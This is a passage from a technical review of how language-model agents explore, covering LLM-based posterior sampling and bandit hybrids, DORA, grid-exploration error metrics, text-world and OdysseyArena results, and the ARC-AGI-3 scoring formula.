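$$\mathcal{M}_k \sim P(\mathcal{M} \mid D_k),$$

a random draw from the agent's current belief.

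In a small environment, a program can store such a belief as a table of counts. It can't do that for a customer's complaint about a broken appliance. Arumugam and Griffiths therefore store the belief as text that lists what the agent knows and how uncertain it is about the rest. Three separately prompted models work on this text:

1. The sampler reads the belief and writes down one specific hypothesis, for example that the code of a lock is 407.
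2. The actor chooses, at each step, the action that would be best if the hypothesis were true.
3. The updater reads the record of the episode and rewrites the belief.

No prompt includes an instruction to explore. The agent explores because the sampler's hypotheses differ from one episode to the next while the belief is uncertain. An episode of $H$ steps takes $H+2$ model calls, so a bandit takes three calls per round.

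### One round with five buttons

Arumugam and Griffiths used Krishnamurthy and colleagues' main five-button problem. The initial belief, written as a sentence, was that each button's average reward has a Beta(1,1) distribution, which treats every value as equally likely.

If the sampler writes 0.35, 0.81, 0.52, 0.14 and 0.60 for buttons A to E, the actor presses B, which has the highest value. The updater then changes B's entry to Beta(2,1) if B gives a reward, or Beta(1,2) if it doesn't, and copies the other four entries unchanged.

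With exact draws, each button has a one in five chance of being pressed in the first round. If the agent presses B and it fails, B's chance of being pressed in the next round falls to 1 in 15. If B succeeds, its chance rises to 1 in 3, so the agent will still probably try another button. If the sampler returned the average of each belief instead of a draw, the agent would be following the greedy algorithm. After a success, B's average is 2/3 and the others' is 1/2, so the agent would always press B again in the next round.

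Arumugam and Griffiths told GPT-4o not to return the average when sampling, but its samples were often close to it. In many runs at a temperature of 1 or below, its hypotheses still favoured the button with the most successes. They expect regret to grow linearly in longer runs at these settings. At a temperature of 1.2, the agent's choices looked more like Thompson sampling, and its regret over 100 rounds was lower than the real algorithm's. This result comes from only 20 runs, and exploring too little can also produce low regret over 100 rounds, just as it produced some of GPT-4's high scores.

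### Codes, words and a river

On the other tasks, posterior sampling is compared with three earlier designs for language model agents. In-context reinforcement learning (ICRL) puts past episodes, or a random subset of them, in the prompt. Reflexion has a model write advice after each episode for use in later ones. In-context policy iteration (ICPI) has models simulate the environment and picks the action with the best simulated outcome.

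| Task | Limit | Regret of posterior sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service | 20 turns | Far below the other agents' if the initial belief included the true solution; otherwise no agent was significantly better |
| Combination lock | 8 attempts | Lowest of the language model agents |
| Wordle | 6 attempts | Lowest of the language model agents |
| River with 3 places | 6 steps per episode | Nearly linear with GPT-4o; similar to the classical algorithm's with o1-mini |
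| River with 4 places | 20 steps per episode | Linear with o1-mini |

The lock's code has three different digits, which allows 720 codes, and Wordle's hidden word has five letters. ICPI never earned a reward in either game. Reflexion's early advice was mostly a general suggestion to try new digits or letters, with no method for choosing them. Replacing GPT-4o with the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 helped every agent, but the best rival design with DeepSeek-R1 still did not do significantly better than posterior sampling with GPT-4o.

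The lock is much easier than DeepSea, even though a random guess has only a 1 in 720 chance of opening it. After each digit, the agent learns whether that digit is in the right place, somewhere else in the code or absent. In DeepSea, the agent learns nothing about the reward from a partly correct sequence.

The river task is closer to that problem. The agent starts at the downstream end, where swimming downstream earns a reward of 0.005. Each attempt to swim upstream succeeds 35 percent of the time, and only the far end gives a reward of 1. Reflexion stopped trying to swim upstream and settled for the small reward. ICRL found the best policy in just over a quarter of its runs and settled for the small reward in 60 percent. Changing the model from GPT-4o to o1-mini made posterior sampling succeed, but it made little difference to Reflexion and made ICRL worse.

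The standard version of this river has six places. Arumugam and Griffiths used three to save money, and even four were too many for the agent. A complete hypothesis has to give a probability and a reward for every combination of place, action and next place, which makes 18 combinations with three places and 32 with four. With three places, GPT-4o sometimes dropped a transition while updating the belief, and the agent stopped learning if the route to the reward depended on that transition. With four, o1-mini's samples kept giving some probability to transitions that did not exist, with invented rewards. The actor also planned badly, often taking the small reward even when the hypothesis it was given was nearly right.

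An ordinary program already keeps a table of 32 rows without losing any, and it solved the three-place river without a language model. A current model could probably keep the table too, but the case for using models here has to rest on tasks like customer service, where no such table exists.

In that task, the agent asks questions or suggests fixes, another model plays the customer, and a third judges whether the problem is solved. GPT-4o wrote the initial belief, a list of possible faults with a probability for each. Sometimes the true fault was not on the list, and posterior sampling cannot add it. Arumugam and Griffiths then showed GPT-4o the real solution while it was writing the list and asked it to include that solution with a plausible probability. With this change, the agent did much better than its rivals. The comparison is uneven because the rivals had no list containing the answer,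 but it suggests that the sampling and updating worked and that the list was the weak point.

### Samples that vary too little

The greedy samples point to a more general weakness. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) asked models to draw numbers from simple distributions, one call at a time. Every model they tested, including Gemini 3.0 Pro, failed clearly, often by favouring numbers such as 7. Raising Qwen3's temperature to as high as 10 did not produce a correct distribution, and at extreme settings many answers were malformed.

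In another test, a model guarded four servers and could inspect one per request. The prompt told it to choose each with equal probability so that an attacker could not predict its choice. An attacker who knows how often the model inspects each server will attack the one it inspects least. This attack succeeds 75 percent of the time when each server is equally likely to be inspected, but it would succeed 99.9 percent of the time against Gemini 3.1 Pro, which almost never inspected one of the servers.

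For exploration, the most damaging sampling error is too little variation. In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026), models asked to generate people's heights with a standard deviation of 10 cm produced heights with a standard deviation between about 1 and 6 cm. An agent using Thompson sampling might have bell-curve beliefs about two arms, one it has tried often (mean 0.6, standard deviation 0.05) and one it has tried rarely (mean 0.4, standard deviation 0.2). Exact draws favour the rarely tried arm about one time in six. If the sampler shrinks both standard deviations to a third, that falls to about one time in 550, so the agent hardly explores even if its written beliefs are correct.

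The harness could remedy this weakness by supplying a random number, because Gu and colleagues found that strong models can convert one into a draw from the required distribution. For a list of possible faults, the harness could instead pick one itself according to the stated probabilities and give the result to the actor.

### When a wrong answer teaches more

Even exact posterior sampling can miss more informative actions, because it only takes actions that might be optimal. In Wordle, an agent that knows three letters repeats them in every guess and tests only two new ones. The agent might learn more from a guess with five new letters, even though that guess could not be the answer.

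Arumugam and Griffiths tested this with eleven arms. One of the arms numbered 1 to 10 gives a reward of 1, and the other nine give nothing. Arm 0 gives $1/(2i)$, where $i$ is the number of the winning arm, so trying it once reveals the winner. Thompson sampling never tries arm 0, because arm 0 cannot be the best. It tries the other ten until it finds the winner, which loses 4.5 in reward on average. Trying arm 0 first loses at most 0.95.

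Information-directed sampling can make that choice. It picks actions at random from a distribution $\pi$ that minimizes

$$\frac{\bigl(\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[\rho(a)]\bigr)^2}{\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[I(a)]},$$

where $\rho(a)$ is the reward the agent expects to lose by taking action $a$, and $I(a)$ is how much it expects to learn about the best course of action. In Arumugam and Griffiths's version, language models estimate both quantities for each action and a program does the minimization. This agent tried arm 0 first and then the winning arm in all ten runs. It also beat posterior sampling on the combination lock. However, it needs two calls for every possible action, or 20 for each digit of the lock, where posterior sampling needs one. It also considers only what the agent will learn from its next step, so it would not solve DeepSea.

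### Choosing what to test

In their exploration tests, Harris and Slivkins use a model only before the first round. It proposes a short list of options, which UCB1 then tests for 1,000 rounds.

This suits problems with too many options to try. One of their tasks was to recommend films to a user from a catalogue of 1,682. UCB1 starts by trying every option once, so in 1,000 rounds it would not get through the catalogue. If a model first picks a set $S$ of candidates, the total regret is

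$$R(T) = T\Bigl[\mu^{\star} - \max_{a\in S}\mu(a)\Bigr] + R_S(T),$$

where $R_S(T)$ is the regret compared with the best candidate in $S$. UCB1 keeps $R_S(T)$ low. It can do nothing about the first term, which is the loss from leaving the best option off the list. A longer list makes that loss smaller but gives UCB1 more to test.

Harris and Slivkins ran the film task for 943 users, with rewards based on their ratings. The table shows the average total reward, out of a possible 1,000.

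| Who picks the films | 10 films | 19 films |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 735 | 675 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 672 | 678 |
| Random choice | 570 | 600 |
| One random film per genre | – | 617 |

Even these small models beat the simple alternatives. But the prompt contained nothing about the user's taste, so the models may have chosen films that most people like. Telling them to ignore popularity changed little.

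In a second task, GPT-4o read the abstract of a scientific paper and proposed titles. The reward was the similarity of a proposed title to the real one, as measured by a separate text-comparison model. Across six fields of physics, the average reward was about 0.70 with one suggestion and 0.74 with five, so testing alternatives added little to the model's first guess. A method that picked five titles of other papers averaged 0.43, but it could not write a title to fit the abstract.

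The last task used open questions such as "What is the purpose of art?", with a contrarian answer as the target. The models' lists scored about 0.5 to 0.6 and usually did best with three or four answers. Random points in the space of text meanings scored less than 0.1, but they are a very weak comparison because most don't correspond to any sensible answer.

### Where regression does better

The models did less well when the same kind of film data was used to test exploitation. Harris and Slivkins gave them 200 past rounds from Nie and colleagues' BanditBench and asked them to choose the best of 20 films for a new user. The table shows the average rating of the chosen film on a scale from 0 to 5.

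| Method | All 200 rounds | Only the 10 most similar past users |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.46 | 3.83 |
| GPT-5-nano | 2.73 | 3.86 |
| Linear regression | 4.06 | – |

Showing the models only the most similar users helped both and raised the small GPT-5-nano to the level of GPT-5.2. Finding the relevant data was apparently the hard part, and the harness had done that for them. Grouping the past users into ten clusters and reporting averages lowered both scores to about 2.5.

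BanditBench's payoffs are linear, which again favoured regression, but regression also costs almost nothing to run. By contrast, giving GPT-4 a Python interpreter raised the cost of one experiment from a few dollars to about $70, and the time from under five minutes to more than six hours.

Regression needs numbers, but it can be used on text if an embedding model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. In *When Do We Need LLMs?*, Berdica, Acero and colleagues (2026) gave such lists to ordinary bandit algorithms and compared them with agents built on Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. On tasks such as sorting bank customers' complaints by type, the ordinary algorithms were at least as accurate and cost much less to run.

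Language models did better when the reward depended on what a text said. Berdica and colleagues asked a model several times to predict each option's reward, then used the average and spread of the predictions in a UCB-style formula. On a film task whose rewards came from features of the text, this method had a regret of 2.6, compared with 8.2 for the best numerical method. On a task with linear numerical rewards, LinUCB beat all the agents that used language models.

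### Changing only how actions are sampled

*DORA Explorer* needs neither a belief about the environment nor a record of average payoffs. It changes how the harness chooses among actions that the model suggests. In a text game, each step works as follows:

1. The model decides whether to act normally or explore. If it explores, it also picks a number $\lambda$ that sets how strongly to favour the most plausible actions.
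2. It lists 20 possible actions, and the harness removes any that the agent has already tried in the same situation.
3. The harness gives each remaining action $a$ a score, $s(a) = 0.8\,\tilde{\mu}(a) - 0.2\,\tilde{\sigma}^2(a)$. Here $\tilde{\mu}$ is the average log-probability that the model assigns to the action's tokens and $\tilde{\sigma}^2$ is their variance, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1.
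4. The harness draws an action with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda s(a)}$.

The random draw therefore happens outside the model, which avoids the problem Gu and colleagues describe. On bandits, a fixed schedule raises $\lambda$ from 0 to 40, so the agent starts by choosing at random and ends nearly greedy. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B on the five buttons over 500 rounds.

| Agent | Regret | Suffix failures |
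|---|---|---|
| UCB | 17.6 | 1% |
| Thompson sampling | 25.7 | 0% |
| DORA | 28.7 | 0% |
| Llama, temperature 1.5 | 34.6 | 0% |
| Greedy | 48.5 | 47% |
| Llama, temperature 0 | 90.0 | 90% |

Pressing buttons at random would have a regret of 80, so Llama did worse than chance at temperature 0. DORA removed most of Llama's regret, but so did raising the temperature to 1.5. The researchers also tuned DORA's settings on a shorter version of the same problem. With nine arms, DORA's regret was 45.9, barely below the greedy algorithm's 46.7. DORA's schedule, like a shrinking $\epsilon$, does not depend on the observed rewards.

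The text games provide better evidence. In TextWorld, where the agent has to find ingredients and follow a recipe, Qwen 2.5 7B scored 31 percent with the best of five prompting methods and 45 percent with DORA. By the same comparison, Mistral Small rose from 62 to 74 percent and Llama 3.1 70B from 67 to 71. In Jericho, a set of long games written for people, at least one prompting method beat DORA with each model, and all scores were below 6 percent. In AlfWorld's household tasks, the smaller models scored 2.8 percent, which amounts to one success in 36 attempts.

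DORA helps mainly by getting agents out of loops. In TextWorld, the Llama 3.1 8B agent repeated an action in the same situation 185 times with DORA, compared with more than 600 times with each prompting method. Trying a new action helped only if the action was also plausible. When the harness chose at random from Qwen's list of new actions, the TextWorld score fell to 15 percent, lower than the 29 percent with no exploration.

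That makes the method dependent on the model's prior knowledge. An action's log-probability measures how likely the action is under the model, not how much the agent would learn from taking it. If the right action looks absurd, as the tank top did to Gemini, DORA will rarely choose it. The method also needs the model's token probabilities, which most commercial providers do not supply.

### Who describes the problem?

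One argument for hybrids is that theorists have proved limits on the regret of classical algorithms. How much of this protection a hybrid keeps depends on which steps the model takes over. If a model proposes candidates and UCB1 tests them, the proof for UCB1 still applies, but only to the candidates on the list. The proofs for posterior sampling assume that the initial belief includes the truth and that updates and draws are correct. Arumugam and Griffiths's agent violated each of these assumptions in at least one task. Its good results are therefore supported by experiments rather than by the proofs, and its failure on the four-place river shows that good performance can end suddenly.

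Another argument for this design is that people can inspect the agent's beliefs. A developer who reads the updater's text can see that a transition has disappeared or that the true fault was never on the list. With an ordinary agent, the only sign might be a poor choice many steps later. But a correct belief does not guarantee a sensible action, as the actor on the river showed. *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026) makes a broader case for building agents this way and includes posterior sampling among its examples.

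The main objection is that someone must first describe the problem in the algorithm's terms. Arumugam and Griffiths wrote a separate sampler prompt for each task. For Wordle, they limited the belief to the hidden word instead of covering every state of the game. For the river task, the initial belief listed the possible rewards as 0, 0.005 and 1. An agent that knows a reward of 1 may exist has a good reason to keep swimming after it finds 0.005. Reflexion and ICRL were given only the range of rewards, zero to one, so part of posterior sampling's advantage may have come from the more specific list. The method also needs repeated episodes, which an agent may not get if its first mistake is irreversible, such as deleting a customer's files.

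A language model could write the description, but then the algorithm can't consider anything the model leaves out. In customer service, this is why the true fault was missing. *Calibration-Gated LLM Pseudo-Observations for Online Contextual Bandits* (2026) describes a safer design, in which a bandit algorithm uses a model's predicted rewards as extra data and gives them less weight the more they differ from the rewards it observes. A safeguard like this is necessary because a badly worded prompt made the combination perform worse than the bandit algorithm alone.

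Sasso, Conserva and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration with Foundation Models*, tested a hybrid that needs almost no description. While a standard reinforcement learning program trained on Atari games, GPT-4o occasionally took over and chose moves based on the screen. The program learned much faster with this help in Freeway, where the player crosses a road mostly by moving up. Sasso and colleagues chose Freeway as a best case because GPT-4o already played it well. In Montezuma's Revenge, GPT-4o identified the need to fetch a key but could not time the jumps to reach it, and it scored zero when playing alone.

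## Searching unfamiliar environments

A bandit problem gives the agent its options at the start, but an agent in an unfamiliar building or software project has to explore to find out what it can do. This also makes wasted effort harder to recognize, because an agent that crosses a room a second time may be lost, or it may be taking the shortest route back to a door it noticed earlier.

Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents*, proposed a way to tell these cases apart using only the agent's moves. They tested 13 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

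### A grid with a hidden chain of tasks

The agent moves one cell at a time on a grid. After each move, the harness reports where the agent is, which directions are open and whether the cell contains a task. To complete a task, the agent has to stand on its cell after completing the tasks it requires. The agent wins by completing a final task, the goal. When it finds a task, it learns the names of the tasks directly before and after that one, but not their locations. The agent can therefore reach a task before completing the ones it requires, and have to search elsewhere and come back.

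The tasks have random names such as D7UX so that the agent cannot guess the chain from prior knowledge. Even the names A, B and C would hint at an order. Most maps have between four and eight tasks, and the agent's move limit is three times the number of open cells on the map.

### Which moves are wasted

At every step, Park and colleagues list the target cells, where the agent could make progress. A target is either an unvisited cell that the agent knows it can enter or the cell of a task that it has found and can now complete. They use the targets to decide how to count a wasted move.

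| Situation | Target cells | A wasted move counts as |
|---|---|---|
| No known task is ready | Unvisited cells | Exploration error |
| The goal is ready | The goal's cell | Exploitation error |
| Other tasks are ready, no unvisited cells remain | Cells of the ready tasks | Exploitation error |
| Other tasks are ready, unvisited cells remain | Both kinds | Both errors |

In the last situation, Park and colleagues accept either choice, because the better one depends on parts of the map the agent has not seen.

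A move is an error if it brings the agent no closer to any target. With targets in several directions, however, nearly every move brings the agent closer to one of them, so an agent could pace up and down a corridor forever without an error. When there is more than one target, Park and colleagues therefore also look for repetition. They take the agent's path since it last entered a new cell or completed a task and calculate a stale score, $S = c + e + n$, where

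- $c$ is the number of loops in the path, which equals the number of different connections between cells that the agent has used, minus the number of different cells, plus 1;
- $e$ counts every crossing of a connection beyond the second;
- $n$ counts every visit to a cell beyond the second.

A move that raises the score is an error. The first two uses of a path don't raise the score, because an agent that explores a dead end has to walk in and back out.

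Suppose A and B are neighbouring cells in a corridor, with unvisited cells beyond both ends, and the agent steps A-B-A-B-A.

| Move | Crossings of A–B | Visits to A | Visits to B | Stale score | Error? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start in A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |
| 1, to B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | No |
| 2, to A | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | No |
| 3, to B | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | Yes |
| 4, to A | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 | Yes |

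The path contains no loop, because the agent used one connection and two cells (1 − 2 + 1 = 0). It crossed the connection two times too many and visited A one time too many, so the score is 0 + 2 + 1 = 3.

The score undercounts wasted moves. When an agent walks twice around a block of four cells, only two of its eight moves raise the score. These are the fourth, which closes the loop, and the eighth, which puts the agent in its starting cell for the third time. A high error rate is therefore good evidence that an agent is wandering, but an agent with a low rate may still be taking an inefficient route.

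### Errors and success

Models that made more exploration errors succeeded less often. A linear fit on the logarithm of the exploration error rate accounts for almost 95 percent of the variation in success ($R^2 = 0.947$), compared with under 1 percent for exploitation errors ($R^2 = 0.006$).

The contrast is partly due to the task's design. An agent can't complete the chain without finding its parts. An agent that finds few tasks also has few chances to make exploitation errors, since these errors count only while a known task is ready. The low figure therefore doesn't show that exploitation is easy or unimportant.

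Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both reached the goal in every run. In the second half of a run, Gemini kept entering new cells on its way to known ones, while Claude went straight to known cells. In one example, Claude avoided unseen cells even though a route through them was just as short and would have given it new information. This difference did not affect success here, but it could matter to an agent that has to work in the same place again.

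Park and colleagues also tested the effect of meaningful names, using four hand-made maps about cooking pasta. GPT-4.1 succeeded in 3 of 20 runs when the maps used codes and in 9 of 20 when they used names such as "Tomato Pasta". Chance alone would produce a gap this wide about one time in twelve. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite succeeded in 5 of 20 runs either way, but with the names its exploration error rate rose from 0.181 to 0.241 and its exploitation error rate fell from 0.091 to 0.015. Unlike the misleading names discussed earlier, these were accurate, but they only helped the agent predict which ingredients a dish needs, not where to find them.

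### The same facts in a list

An agent may move back and forth between known cells because it doesn't try to find new ones, or because it has lost track of where it has been. Park and colleagues' next experiment bears on this question. After every move, a simple program added a record of the map to the prompt. The record listed the cells the agent had visited, the open cells it hadn't, the tasks it had found and the tasks that were ready. The agent could have worked out every entry from earlier messages.

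| Model | Map record | Success (%) | Exploration error | Exploitation error | Moves in successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | No | 63.0 | 0.297 | 0.160 | 92.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 92.6 | 0.053 | 0.044 | 66.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | No | 51.9 | 0.172 | 0.135 | 94.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Yes | 88.9 | 0.030 | 0.071 | 68.0 |

When a program kept track of the map, GPT-4.1 succeeded in 25 of 27 runs, up from 17 of 27 without it, and its exploration errors fell by more than 80%. Most of its apparent reluctance to explore therefore disappeared.

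Poor memory is too simple an explanation for this failure, because the record also identified the open cells the model had not yet entered. A model that remembered every message perfectly would still have to work these out. A list of unvisited cells also works as a suggestion to visit them, much as Karim and Keon's list of untried candidates reduced repeated measurements. Of the four prompts that Park and colleagues compared, a direct instruction to explore gave GPT-4.1 its highest success rate, so the model had some ability to explore more without help keeping track of cells.

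Models don't always use the history in their prompts. *EmbodiedMemory-Bench* (2026) examined 400 failed runs in which GPT-5.4-mini had its full history available. In three of the four groups of tasks, the most common fault was acting against earlier evidence, such as relying on an outdated location.

### Exploring before there is a task

Some agents stop exploring almost as soon as they start, which forgetting cannot explain. Ye and colleagues, whose training method rewards discovery, found many such cases when they let agents explore before giving them a task. The agents had up to 100 steps in each of three text worlds: AlfWorld, a household simulation; ScienceWorld; and TextCraft, a game about gathering materials and making things from them.

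The simulator lists places, objects and possible actions as checkpoints, and the researchers scored each agent by checkpoint coverage, the share of them it discovered. After exploring, each agent wrote a summary of what it had learned. The small model Qwen3-4B then attempted a task in the same world with that summary in its prompt. Because the same model attempted every task, differences in its success reflect the quality of the exploration and the summary.

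| Explorer | Average coverage (%) | Change in Qwen3-4B's success (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89.5 | +8.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.3 | +2.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.9 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.5 | −2.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.2 | −0.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on tasks | 18.8 | −0.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on tasks | 12.6 | −1.2 |

Agents had low coverage either because they used their steps inefficiently or because they stopped early. In ScienceWorld, Llama and Claude each used about 98 of their 100 steps, but Llama discovered only 34 percent of the checkpoints, compared with Claude's 89 percent. The task-trained Qwen2.5-7B stopped after about 7 steps. In an AlfWorld bedroom, one task-trained agent looked around once and stopped exploring. It then wrote a summary containing general facts about households and a remark that it still needed to explore.

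Exploring first worsened later performance in all three worlds with all five weaker explorers. The losses are small, and each world has only one baseline, so a baseline that scored high by chance could make all five explorers look harmful there. But a vague or incomplete summary could plausibly distract the model that uses it. In a separate AlfWorld test, ten steps of exploration reduced Qwen3-4B's success even when the explorer was an agent trained to explore.

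A good summary can save an agent much trial and error. In one simulated kitchen, agents had to cool a mug and put it on the coffee machine. An agent trained to explore had learned the necessary commands beforehand and finished in 7 steps. An agent trained only on tasks eventually found the mug but tried to cool it without standing at the fridge. The simulator returned "Nothing happens", and the agent repeated the same command until it reached its 100-step limit.

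Ye and colleagues' alternating training worked best with five task attempts for every exploration attempt. The table shows Qwen3-4B's average success across the three worlds, this time when the same model both explores and does the task.

| Training | Straight to the task (%) | After exploring (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.4 | 21.2 |
| Tasks only | 73.9 | 73.5 |
| Exploration only | 48.7 | 52.1 |
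| Both | 77.2 | 79.5 |

Exploring first helped only the models that had learned to explore. Their gain was just 2.3 points, even though exploring can take longer than the task. It could be worthwhile for an agent that has many tasks to do in one place, but Ye and colleagues note that many real environments are too large to explore fully in advance.

The training itself added a larger gain of 3.3 points, without any separate exploration phase. It also made agents less likely to get stuck. In failed runs, the share of repeated actions fell from 63 to 25 percent, and agents recovered from errors 20 percent of the time, while agents trained only on tasks never recovered.

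### Rules that only trial can reveal

In a household, an agent can guess most of the rules. In *OdysseyArena*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) built four simulations where the agent has to discover the rules, with up to 200 steps per task. They also ran a version with the rules stated in the prompt. The table gives the percentage of successful runs, or the profit for trading.

| Simulation | What the agent has to discover | People | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | Gemini, told the rules |
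|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lights | Which lights must be on or off before another will switch | 82% | 44% | 100% |
| Software project | Which versions of the packages work together | 78% | 66% | 97% |
| Power grid | How wind and solar output rise and fall over time | 25% | 30% | 17% |
| Trading | How hidden factors move share prices | +93% | +68% | +135% |

Gemini solved every lights task when it knew the rules, so its failures there came from not discovering the rules. This doesn't explain the power grid results, where Gemini did worse when it knew the rules. The trading result also has little to do with exploration. The agent sees all the prices and news whatever it buys, so it doesn't need to take a risk to learn. A script that bought nothing for the first few days and then fitted a linear model to the data made a 192 percent profit.

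Xu and colleagues read 47 of Gemini's failed runs and found limited exploration in 38, memory problems in 27, repeated attempts at failed actions in 13, and poor planning in only 2. A run could have several faults, so at least 18 must have had both limited exploration and memory problems.

The paper illustrates limited exploration with an example from the lights task. Suppose light 3 switches on only if light 2 is on and light 1 is off. The agent turns on light 2, finds that light 3 now works, and concludes that light 2 was the only condition. It can discover the mistake only by trying light 3 again with light 1 on. Better recall would not help, because the agent has never made the observation it needs.

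The harness may have caused some of the memory problems. It kept the agent's actions and their results but dropped the model's reasoning after every step, so an agent that had formed a theory about the lights would have had to work it out again from those actions and results. Dropping the reasoning can also affect scores in games, as the next section describes.

Xu and colleagues also varied how many past turns the model could see in the software task. Gemini succeeded in 71 percent of runs with the last 50 turns, 77 percent with 100, 70 percent with 150 and 66 percent with 200. The researchers infer that too long a history confuses the model. But the standard task ends after 120 steps. If that limit applied here, the model saw the whole history in both the 150-turn and 200-turn settings, so the four-point gap between them was due to chance. That would make the advantage of 100 turns less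 convincing.

### Failing to look and failing to remember

One way to separate the two faults is to give a model observations that another explorer has collected. *Theory of Space* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used this method in an environment of three connected rooms containing twelve objects. In the first condition, the agent had up to 20 steps to learn the layout from text or images, then answered questions about where things were. In the second, the models received observations collected by a script that looked in every direction from each place it visited and needed only about 9 steps. In the third, they received the true map.

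| Model and type of observation | Own exploration (%) | Script's exploration (%) | True map (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, text | 72.0 | 83.9 | about 95 |
| GPT-5.2, images | 46.0 | 57.1 | about 95 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, text | 81.5 | 86.7 | about 95 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, images | 57.3 | 60.5 | about 95 |

The difference between the first and second columns shows how many points better exploration adds, and the difference between the second and third shows how many the model loses in building and maintaining its map. With text, GPT-5.2 loses 12 points to exploration and 11 to mapping. With images, the mapping loss is more than three times the exploration loss.

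Both faults appeared in the runs. GPT-5.2 tended to go through each new door immediately, leaving its current room half explored. When asked for their maps along the way, the models often recorded an object's position correctly and later replaced it with a wrong one. Three people who tried the image version averaged 96 percent after about 10 steps, though on only five scenes.

Keeping a record can reduce an agent's repeated searching without helping it find what it has missed. In *MNIST-PRO*, Toh, Majumder and colleagues (2026) hid a picture of two handwritten digits and let the agent see it only through a small movable window. Some agents had to write down the coordinates and contents of each glimpse. For Gemini 3.7 Flash, this cut the share of moves to areas it had already seen from 45 to 14 percent. But it still missed one of the digits completely in 23 of 100 runs, compared with 24 when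 it wrote only free-form notes. Its accuracy rose from 6 to 28 percent, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 20 to 14. Unlike Park and colleagues' record, this one was written by the model and did not list the places it had yet to see.

The agents had often seen enough to answer correctly. When software combined Claude 5 Opus's glimpses into one picture, the model's accuracy rose from 13 to 67 percent. Other agents stopped too soon. Toh and colleagues found that in 238 of the 323 runs where the agent named only one digit, it had not seen any part of the other. These agents typically stopped after about 15 of the 78 available steps.

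Keeping a record of past observations cannot by itself prevent an agent from ending its search too soon. In La Malfa, Alon and colleagues' *Explore, Map, Remember, Decide* (2026), an agent searches a building during an evacuation alarm to check that nobody is left inside, then chooses the safest room for people to gather in. Without an external notepad, most of the models lost track of some objects they had seen. Even with a notepad, two of the three commercial models (Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol) ended the search early. The eight open-weight models left rooms unvisited in 95 percent of their runs. Reasoning was turned off or set low for most of the commercial models to save money, so these results may understate what those models can do.

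A record can also do harm if the environment changes. *When Memory Lies* (2026) tested agents on a frozen grid where ice could thaw into holes. Agents that relied on an unfiltered record of the map died in 74 percent of runs, usually by walking into a new hole within the first 15 steps. Agents without any memory died in only 28 percent, but they explored slowly and ran out of time in about 32 percent. When the environment can change, an agent needs to recheck what it has already seen. Park and colleagues' measure could count many of those checks as errors, because on their maps an agent learns nothing new from a cell it has already visited.

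## Games with no instructions

In the lights and software simulations, agents had to discover the rules but knew the goal. In ARC-AGI-3, a set of video games, they have to discover both by acting. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit founded by François Chollet and Mike Knoop, released the games in March 2026. Their two predecessors, from 2019 and 2025, used still puzzles in which the solver infers a pattern from a few examples.

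### What the player sees

Each game in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo the last action or click on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts. A language model learns from its prompt only that it is playing a game, that it should try to win and how to format its reply.

Every game has at least six levels. The first is so easy that random play sometimes solves it, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The designers left out letters, numbers and familiar symbols, so a player can't guess that a key opens a door or that green means "go". They assumed some knowledge that people have without being taught, such as that objects persist, things fall and bounce, and some things pursue goals.

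Ten members of the public tried each game. The foundation included a game only if at least two of them finished every level the first time they encountered it. People can solve every game in that sense, although many individual attempts failed. The foundation published 25 games as a demonstration and kept 110 hidden. It uses half of the hidden games, the semi-private set, to test commercial models, and the other half for a contest.

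### Turning actions into a score

The score depends on how many actions an agent needs compared with people. If the agent completes level $l$ in $a_l$ actions and the human baseline is $h_l$, the level's score is

$$S_l = \min\left(1.15,\; \frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)^2.$$

The baseline is the number of actions the median person took, among those who completed the level. If that person needed 20 actions and the agent needs 40, the agent scores (20/40)² = 25 percent. The agent scores 0 on any level it does not complete.

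Later levels count for more. In a game with $n$ levels, of which the agent completes the first $k$, the score is

$$E = \min\left(\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l},\; \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l\,S_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l}\right).$$

An agent that plays the first three of six levels at the human pace and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/21, or about 29 percent. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

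As written, the formula allows a level to score up to 1.15² ≈ 132 percent, although the paper's text gives the maximum as 115 percent. In either case, fast levels can make up for slow ones, so an agent can reach the full game score of 100 percent without matching people on every level.

The foundation stops a model once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level, to save money. A completed level therefore scores at least 4 percent, and a level the model hasn't completed by then scores zero.

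The measure counts the moves an agent makes in the game but not the computation it uses to choose them. An agent can therefore reason for an hour between two moves, or simulate thousands of moves, without lowering its score.

The score also combines the actions spent exploring with those spent executing a plan. Suppose a player who already knows the rules needs 12 actions for the level with a baseline of 20. The typical person then spends about 8 actions learning the rules. An agent that takes 40 actions scores 25 percent, whether it spent 28 of them learning or learned as fast as people do and then carried out its plan badly.

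### Trying everything

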